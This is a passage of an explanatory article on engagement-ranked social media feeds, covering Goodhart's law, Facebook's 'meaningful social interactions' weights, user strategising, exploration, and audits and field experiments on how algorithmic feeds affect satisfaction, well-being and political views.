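which here means halving every score. That leaves the order unchanged, but the order can change if some kinds of item have noisier scores than others. Say a news report scores 4 and its kind has an error variance of 1, while a celebrity story scores 5 and its kind has an error variance of 3. The estimates are then 4 × 1/2 = 2 for the report and 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 for the celebrity story, so the report should go first. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, remarks that this looks like the easiest kind of error to beat, but that the calculation often isn't feasible. A recommender system has a more basic problem, since nobody can estimate the variance of the error without some separate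 measure of value.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* lists four ways this can happen, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The loss in the table is the "regressional" kind, which needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. In the "causal" kind, raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because something else had been driving both. In the "adversarial" kind, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends.

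The damage depends a lot on how common extreme errors are. They are very rare when errors follow a bell curve but much more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed. For example, the chance of an error above x might then shrink only in proportion to 1/x³.

An item of average value, 0, needs an error of 10 to reach a score of 10, while an item with a value of 2 needs an error of only 8. On a bell curve, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10, so the more valuable item has a huge advantage. With the heavy tail, an error above 8 is only about twice as likely, (10/8)³. Items with a value near 2 are also about a seventh as common as items with a value near 0, which outweighs that twofold advantage, so most of the items that reach 10 then have ordinary value and a very large error.

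*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then

average value of items scoring at least t → average value of all items, as t increases

In the limit, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve, but shows that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when errors follow a power law.

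An item's error may also be linked to its value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case in which low-value items tend to have the largest errors. In that case, the value of the top-scoring items falls as the score rises. A dull article with a misleading headline would be an example of a low-value item with a large error, since its publisher has more to gain from such a headline than the publisher of a good article does.

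It isn't clear how heavy the tails are in real feeds. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that reactions per post are heavy-tailed across 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations. Outlets with low quality ratings averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 915 for those with high ratings. But the number of reactions depends partly on how many people Facebook showed each post to, and the heavy tail could come from value as well as from error. Ranking formulas also add up predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so scores have a ceiling and never reach the theorem's limit.

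Even with that ceiling, a rare error can still put an item at the top if typical scores are low enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why people see ads featuring earwax and toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on an ordinary ad, so if even 0.1% of people click on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the software treats it as a success. It doesn't count the people who leave the page as soon as they see the picture.

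### When producers respond

The table assumes a fixed pool of items, but on a real platform people can see which items do well and make new ones like them. Once a system has picked out ads about toenail fungus, for example, advertisers make more of those ads.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call clickbait one of the earliest recognised failures of recommender systems. Systems that optimised for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles, so companies added measures that were harder to game, such as time spent on the page, and later trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Each new measure has its own errors, which producers can find and exploit. TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests this may be why videos under 15 seconds still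 dominate there, even though TikTok has dropped its limit on length.

The rewards for finding such an error are large. According to the same essay, a post that is 10% more engaging than another by the same person might get a hundred times the reach, because the algorithm compounds the difference over time.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed's goal would change from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research that watching passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

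The company also had a commercial motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the service.

Facebook measured MSI in points.

| Action | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
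| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, 34 significant comments were worth more than a thousand likes.

A long comment can be a sign that two friends are catching up or that the writer is furious. In late 2017 an employee raised the same problem with the emoji reactions, which include an angry face. The employee pointed out that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, whereas a post about a fight between politicians would get angry faces worth five likes each. Colleagues replied that the company knew about the risk and was working to avoid it.

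The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved, while time spent fell as predicted. One memo found that people considered posts from close contacts more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive content. A BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".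 He had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". Parties have an obvious motive to blame the algorithm for their own negativity, but the complaints are harder to dismiss because publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. This is weaker evidence, because that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking.

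In November 2019 Facebook's researchers found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political and health misinformation than on other political and health posts. The next month one of them pointed out that the angry reaction worked as the opposite of a dislike button. People used it to object to a post, but the formula by then counted it as four likes, so they were shown more of the same. A July 2020 report found that the number of "haha" reactions on a political post was a strong negative predictor of whether viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. The formula should therefore have subtracted points for "haha" reactions on political posts, but it added them.

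Facebook made a series of changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Facebook decides to lower the weight of emoji reactions, keeping it equal for all of them |
| First half of 2020 | The weight of a reshare falls from 30 to 1.5, while comments keep a high weight |
| Spring 2020 | For political and health posts, Facebook reduces the boost for content likely to do well further down a chain of reshares |
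| September 2020 | The angry face drops to 0, "wow", "haha" and the sad face to 1, and "love" and "care" to 2 |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

Treating anger and affection as worth the same number of likes is a judgement about their value, although in January 2020 an employee said the weights were equal out of caution about making such judgements.

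In early tests, the change to reshare chains had reduced the spread of false content, so the integrity team proposed extending it beyond political and health posts. The company used MSI itself to decide whether to make this repair to MSI. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

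The repairs may also have had side effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that once reshares had lost most of their weight, comments mattered far more than anything else, so posts designed to provoke comments probably did even better. This is a plausible guess, but the essay acknowledges that the leaked documents can't confirm it. Employees did warn about a related problem in September 2020, when people were posting spammy photos and offering a discount code in return for comments of "OK" or "Yes".

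In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, denied that the company ignores inconvenient research and accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He added that some proposed fixes have worse trade-offs than the problems they address. That is a reasonable general point, but his reply doesn't discuss the MSI weights. Other company representatives addressed the ranking change more directly. Spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, accepted that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and said that for sensitive topics such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

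The case also shows a limit of testing new weights on old posts. When Li and Gao swapped one set of X's weights for another, the order of the posts barely changed. But those posts had already been written. If the Polish party's account is right, much of a weight's effect comes later, when people learn what it rewards and change what they write.

### When users respond

Users can also learn how a system works and change their behaviour to influence it. When deciding whether to "like" a song, a strategic user may consider which songs the system will play next as well as whether they enjoy this one. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to test whether users do this. They analysed data from 657 participants after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results.

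Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. Half were told they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half were told the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing about how it worked. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from what they believed.

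Participants who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. People expecting personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time, as if hurrying to give the system more feedback.

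Cen and colleagues argue against the explanation that people press a like button more after reading about likes because they think the researchers want them to. They point out that participants who had read about listening time used the buttons less than those who had read nothing, though the listening-time instructions didn't mention the buttons. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour without hinting at which actions mattered.

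These are good replies, but one result fits them less well. If people press "like" to steer what they hear later, reading about likes should have a larger effect on those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. They suggest participants brought habits from services such as Spotify, where they already assume likes matter. Some of the response to the instructions may also have been simple compliance.

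Participants also described what they do outside the laboratory. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted more of it. Others said they don't press "like" on some songs they enjoy, for fear of getting too many similar ones. Some keep several accounts or use private browsing so that a link from a friend doesn't affect their recommendations. About 47% of the answers described deliberate steering, but that figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, its results varied widely over ten runs, and the question included examples of steering.

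A like is therefore partly a message to the system. This can make it more informative, since someone who presses "like" on a song they dislike, to ask for more punk, is still telling the system about their taste. But a model that treats the like as an opinion of that song will wrongly infer that they enjoyed it.

What users mean by a like depends partly on how they think the system works, so it can change when the system does. Suppose a company tests a new algorithm and likes go up. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or, as Cen and colleagues point out, they may enjoy them less and be pressing the button more often to steer the algorithm towards something else. The company would see the same increase in either case.

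### Learning only from what was shown

Even if every like were a sincere and accurate sign of value, a system could get stuck with a bad choice, because it gets no new data about items it doesn't show.

Suppose a system has two cooking videos to recommend. In the long run, 10% of viewers would like video A and 15% would like video B. The system shows each one 20 times. By chance, A gets three likes, or 15%, and B gets one, or 5%. From then on, the system always shows the video with the higher observed rate.

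The system shows video A a thousand more times, and A's measured like rate settles at around 10%. Video B's measured rate stays at 5% because nobody is watching B. The system has corrected its overestimate of A but will almost certainly never correct its underestimate of B, so it loses about five likes for every hundred views. Such an underestimate doesn't take exceptionally bad luck, since a video with B's true rate of 15% gets at most one like from 20 viewers about 18% of the time.

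On a real platform, the items that a system favours early also gain from being seen. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early moved up the list, where more people noticed and downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups that had started out identical. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, predicted its success poorly. On Twitter, the top 1% of authors received 80% of all views, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. We can't tell from this share how much of the concentration is due to feedback, because some authors are also better than others.

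Feedback may also make the selection problem worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that feedback loops between an algorithm and its surroundings can produce heavy-tailed errors.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item other than the current favourite to learn about it. Suppose the system shows B in one of every ten recommendations. After 1,000 more recommendations, 100 more people have seen B and about 15 have liked it. B's observed rate is now 16 out of 120, or 13%, while A's is around 10%, so the system switches to B. If it keeps showing A a tenth of the time, the overall rate is 14.5%, compared with 10% if it had stayed with A and 15% if it had shown only B from the start.

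Exploration reduces clicks when the first impression was right. If B's true rate had been 5%, showing it a tenth of the time would have lowered the overall rate from 10% to 9.5%. The loss is larger when the alternatives are much worse, as most items in a large library are. In Collins and colleagues' study, users of the digital library clicked on the algorithms' choices about eleven times as often as on random articles. If that ratio held, giving a tenth of the recommendations to random articles would reduce clicks by about 9%.

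Engineers can reduce the harm from exploring by doing less of it as the data build up, or by favouring items the system knows little about over ones that have already done badly. Some algorithms are designed to balance learning about items against recommending those already known to do well, and TikTok is known for exploring a lot. Some users still get worse recommendations, while most of the benefit goes to later users and to the makers of overlooked items.

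Exploration also improves only the system's estimate of the signal. If B gets more likes because its presenter spends the first ten seconds asking for them, random showings will help the system detect B's extra likes sooner, and it will recommend B to everyone.

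## What have audits and experiments found in real feeds?

A ranking formula with all these faults can still do little damage in practice, so researchers have also studied real feeds. Some run audits, which compare the posts an algorithm picks for someone with the posts a different rule would have picked. Others run field experiments, changing people's feeds for days or months and measuring the effects.

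Critics of engagement ranking often argue that feeds differ from what users say they want, harm users, and harm society. These three claims need separate evidence, because a feed could show people posts they would rather not see without harming them, and could harm society even if it gave everyone exactly what they asked for.

### The Twitter audit

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets from their usual engagement-ranked feed, so that they couldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

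Participants then saw the twenty or so tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people choose to follow. Earlier studies found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow angry accounts.

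The table gives the differences between the feeds in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a random tweet from the engagement feed scores higher than one from the chronological feed, so 50% would mean no difference. The conversion is approximate because it assumes the scores follow bell curves.

| Measure | Engagement feed minus chronological feed | Chance that the engagement feed's tweet scores higher |
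|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 | 58% |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 | 57% |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
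| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

The engagement feed made readers feel happier (by 0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests for retention should favour posts that put people in a good mood.

The last two rows show that users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, but slightly preferred unranked tweets when the subject was politics. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the service with the engagement feed, so for political tweets their behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

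The audit covers only the top of each feed at one moment. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey: 56% identified as Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. The descriptions of the tweets seem reliable, because the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the same tweets.

### A feed sorted by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. A tweet got 1 point if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want them. The simulated feed consisted of the ten tweets with the most points, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

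The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostile tweets became rarer mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer tweets by Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans. The simulated feed and the engagement feed did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

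This result suggests that stated preferences can contain the same prejudice as quick reactions. Agan and colleagues had found that Facebook's feed favoured friends of the user's own race more than users said they wanted. Political bias seems to work differently, since people still ask for less content from the other side after they stop to think.

A small change to how the rule broke ties removed most of the problem. There were only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. When the researchers ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, instead of ordering them at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

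The simulation makes stated preferences look better than they would in practice because it used people's real answers. A platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers, and such predictions are weak. But the simulation also makes stated preferences look worse, because it could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if the pool contained any.

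### Likes, reposts and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examined which engagement signals are responsible for the mismatch. The researchers surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed.

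They compared the results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the reverse order).

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's algorithm boosts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
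| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly follow, like and repost accounts that share their values, but the algorithm's boosts correlate negatively with Democrats' values and hardly at all with Republicans'. In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

A user's feed may still match their values when the correlation is negative, though less well than the pool of posts it is drawn from. The correlation describes which posts in that pool get a boost, and the pool already suits the user.

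Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X's published 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. A Democrat who argues with a post about tradition may therefore get more posts like it, and reply to those too. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* also said they got more of the same when they engaged with a post because they were worried about it, disagreed with it or wanted to support someone.

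The explanation is plausible, but this study offers little evidence for it. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and the researchers had labels for only 961 engagement events, from 149 people. If replies made up the same share of the labelled events, the figures for replies rest on about 65 events. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational and that the mechanism still needs testing.

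Support also came from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, in a reply reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, content designed to make people angry, but that X had since fixed this. In July, the company had boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account of the cause is useful because X can trace which prediction lifted a post. His figure for the improvement is harder to assess without knowing how X measured ragebait, and the study has no comparable figure because it measured values such as tradition and caring, not anger.

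A related experiment let people build feeds around the values they wanted to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that the order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with their order in X's engagement feed, and concludes that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want. But a ranking based only on values ignores a post's topic and whether the user knows its author, so it would probably differ a lot from any feed that people enjoyed using.

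Feeds do differ from what users say they want, but the strongest evidence comes from a single platform and concerns politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* adds some support from elsewhere. The young adults it studied clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. On most subjects other than politics, the gap may be small, or users may even prefer the algorithm's selection, as they did across all tweets in the 2023 audit.

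### What happens without the algorithm

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is chronological order. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

Platforms reported that use fell in their long-running chronological groups, and it also fell in shorter tests. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2018 Facebook test in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In experiments that academics ran with Meta in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Some people may have been glad to spend less time there, but the 20% drop suggests that many users found the chronological feed less worthwhile.

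The chronological feeds also had worse content in some respects. In the 2020 experiments, untrustworthy content made up a 70% larger share of views on Facebook and a 20% larger share on Instagram. Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 8% more posts that the company classed as "marginally abusive".

These results are strong evidence against expecting chronological order to reduce bad content in a feed, but they don't show that predicting clicks keeps it out. The normal feeds may have done better because their ranking formulas also push down low-quality posts, and predicted engagement may have been pushing those posts up.

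Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, particularly in politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg similarly wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure in a ranked feed because the ranking itself can create a correlation between them. Suppose four posts each score 1 or 2 for engagement and 1 or 2 for quality, in every combination, so the two scores are unrelated. If the system shows only posts with a total of at least 3, it drops the post with two low scores. Among the remaining three, engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.5, because a post with a low score on one needed a high score on the other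 to be shown.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoided some of these difficulties by comparing each user's posts with other posts by the same user. They collected more than ten million posts with links to news sites from seven platforms in January 2024, and rated the sites by combining assessments from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. On every platform, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. Across the platforms, the gap in engagement between the worst and best sites was about 7%.

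Mastodon, one of the seven platforms, doesn't rank posts by engagement, so an algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users' preferences may be responsible. On X, the effect of quality on views was a fifth as large as its effect on engagement, so X's feed only partly reflected what users engaged with. Likes and reshares are revealed preferences, so the study shows that people react more to links from worse sites, but not that they would choose those sites on reflection. News from better sites was also far more common and got much more engagement in total.

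### When a short test gives the wrong answer

Facebook tested a feed with fewer of the quality terms on a random group of users, which gave engagement predictions more influence. The biggest change was to switch off the terms that push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Compared with other users, this group was more active by most measures after a month and saw about 0.4% more posts, but was less active after two years.

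YouTube found the same pattern in reverse when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group with the old ranking.

| | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms | Activity up after one month | Activity down after two years |
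| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

A standard launch test lasts a week or two. If the early trends had appeared by then, the test would have favoured clickbait on Facebook and tabloid videos on YouTube. Both results would have been wrong even by the companies' own standard, which is how much people use the service.

Both accounts are second-hand, from books that draw on company sources, and neither gives the size of the later effect or explains what changed. Users may slowly tire of clickbait, or some may leave after too many bad sessions. Either way, the later figures are better evidence of value, because people knew by then what they were getting.

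These cases support part of the argument for engagement signals, because a company that measures activity over years has a commercial reason to care about quality. They are also the clearest evidence that ranking by predicted engagement, with little correction, serves users badly. They don't show that users were unhappy, because the companies measured only use.

### Are users worse off?

Two large field experiments asked people directly about their well-being. In the first, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Some switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, some switched the other way, and the rest kept the feed they already used. Neither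 switch had a significant effect on well-being.

The second experiment compared the usual feeds with five new ones. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Their sample of 9,386 people included a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. Each of the others got one of five algorithms that relied on AI classifiers:

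- one moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
- one did the same and also moved down insults and outrage;
- one replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- one replaced them with political posts that both sides would probably find valuable;
- one added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

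The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being either. They scored slightly lower than the usual feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, on a four-question index of people's recent experiences on social media. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

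These results are compatible with the Twitter audit's finding that the engagement feed makes people angrier, because a tweet can annoy someone for a minute without affecting how they feel about their life seven weeks later. Averages could also hide harm to a minority, and neither experiment compared using social media with not using it. Still, the experiments don't support the claim that engagement ranking makes the average adult unhappier than the alternatives researchers have tried.

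### Effects on political views

Most experiments on whether feeds harm society have measured political attitudes, especially affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, although the chronological feed considerably changed the political content people saw.

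Gauthier and colleagues found a reason to be careful about that result. Among the roughly 3,800 participants who already used X's algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed made no difference to their political views, just as in the 2020 experiments. But among the roughly 1,200 who already used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

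Data from browser extensions suggest why. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal ones. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on also started following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these activists' posts would still appear after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off could therefore miss an effect that had already happened.

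Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on polarisation or which party people identified with.

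It isn't clear that this is harmful. Conservatives may think the algorithm corrected an imbalance, and liberals may think the opposite. Both have some reason to object to a ranking that changes people's opinions when nobody asked for that, but the experiment can't show whether the new opinions were worse.

Polarisation is easier to judge, since many people on both sides would like less of it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, showing them more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

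The five feeds tested by Stray and colleagues had a similar effect, together narrowing the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. The effects were clearest for the feed that ranked insults and outrage lower and the feed that added news.

The result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. Even if the feeds had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Fewer than half of the participants answered the final survey. But all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found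 with a different method, so it is probably real but small.

### Does a better feed cost the company money?

Stray and colleagues found that their feeds cut active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's own algorithm had not already maximised time spent. At least on X, some feeds seem able to both reduce polarisation and keep people on the site longer.

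This isn't true of every change. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski describes an experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their use to other platforms. A separate survey experiment found that toxic posts arouse curiosity. Some of the difference may be because hiding a post leaves a gap, whereas most of the feeds in the larger experiment replaced posts or only reordered them. For a company that depends on advertising, the cost of a better feed probably varies with the platform and with what replaces the missing posts.

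### What people post when the feed changes

All these experiments changed what some people saw but left almost everyone else's feed alone, so the available posts still came from people writing for the existing algorithm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss a second effect, in which people learn from the ranking what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The parties and publishers that complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking change described the same process from their own experience.

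Stalinski reports an experiment in which people who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, this effect would build on itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% fall in the toxicity people see makes their own posts 2% less toxic. Their readers then see a further 2% less, which makes those readers' posts another 0.4% less toxic, and so on. The toxicity people see would fall by 12.5% in total, but an experiment on a few thousand scattered users would detect only the first 10%.

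The same reasoning means that experiments may understate the harm from engagement ranking, as Stray and colleagues also point out, but it doesn't establish how large that harm is. People who make a living from attention would adapt to a new ranking too. Of the three claims, harm to society is the hardest to judge, because the measured effects are small and these experiments can't measure the effect that critics worry about most.

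Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, a change other countries may treat as a trial. Defaults matter, since 76% of participants in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default. Going by the 2020 results, Australians who stayed on the new default would use these services less, and would see more untrustworthy posts unless the platforms kept their quality filters. Their political views might not change much at first, because they would still be following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

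## Can value be worked out from behaviour with better statistics?

Chronological feeds discard most of the information in people's behaviour, and surveys cover only a tiny share of views. A company could instead keep its behavioural data and interpret it better. It would need a model of how valuing something leads people to click, reply or come back, to work backwards from what they did to what they valued.

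In such a model, value is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can record directly but whose effects can be recorded. School tests rely on the same idea. Nobody can see a pupil's reading ability, but examiners can estimate it from the answers, given a model of how ability changes the chance of getting each question right. The estimate is only as good as that model. If pupils do well by always picking the longest answer, their scores don't measure reading ability.

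### Predicting behaviour and inferring its cause

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (*The Inversion Problem*, 2023) call working back from behaviour to value "inversion" and argue that it is a different task from prediction. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander wants to know how far away an object is, but the sonar records only how long a sound takes to bounce back. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second, an echo after two seconds means the object is 1,500 metres away. The actual speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, so converting time to distance requires some physics. Software that only predicted the timing of the next echo could be extremely accurate without giving the commander a distance.

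Their main example, similar to that of the party guest and the bowl of chips, is a "smart pantry" that reorders whatever its owner eats. An owner who has trouble resisting Doritos gets more and larger bags. The pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner wanted to eat fewer Doritos.

Kleinberg and colleagues know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning to solve this problem, but one starting point they suggest is to compare quick behaviours with deliberate ones. If many people click on a kind of post but few read to the end, the clicks may be mostly automatic. A company could give the deliberate behaviours more weight. This would reduce the error but not remove it, because even finishing an article can be partly automatic. To go further, the company would need to know how fast the error shrinks as choices become more deliberate, but psychologists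 mostly know the direction of such effects, not their size.

Another idea is to survey a small sample of people, learn how their behaviour relates to their answers, and use that to predict how everyone else would answer. Some platforms already do this.

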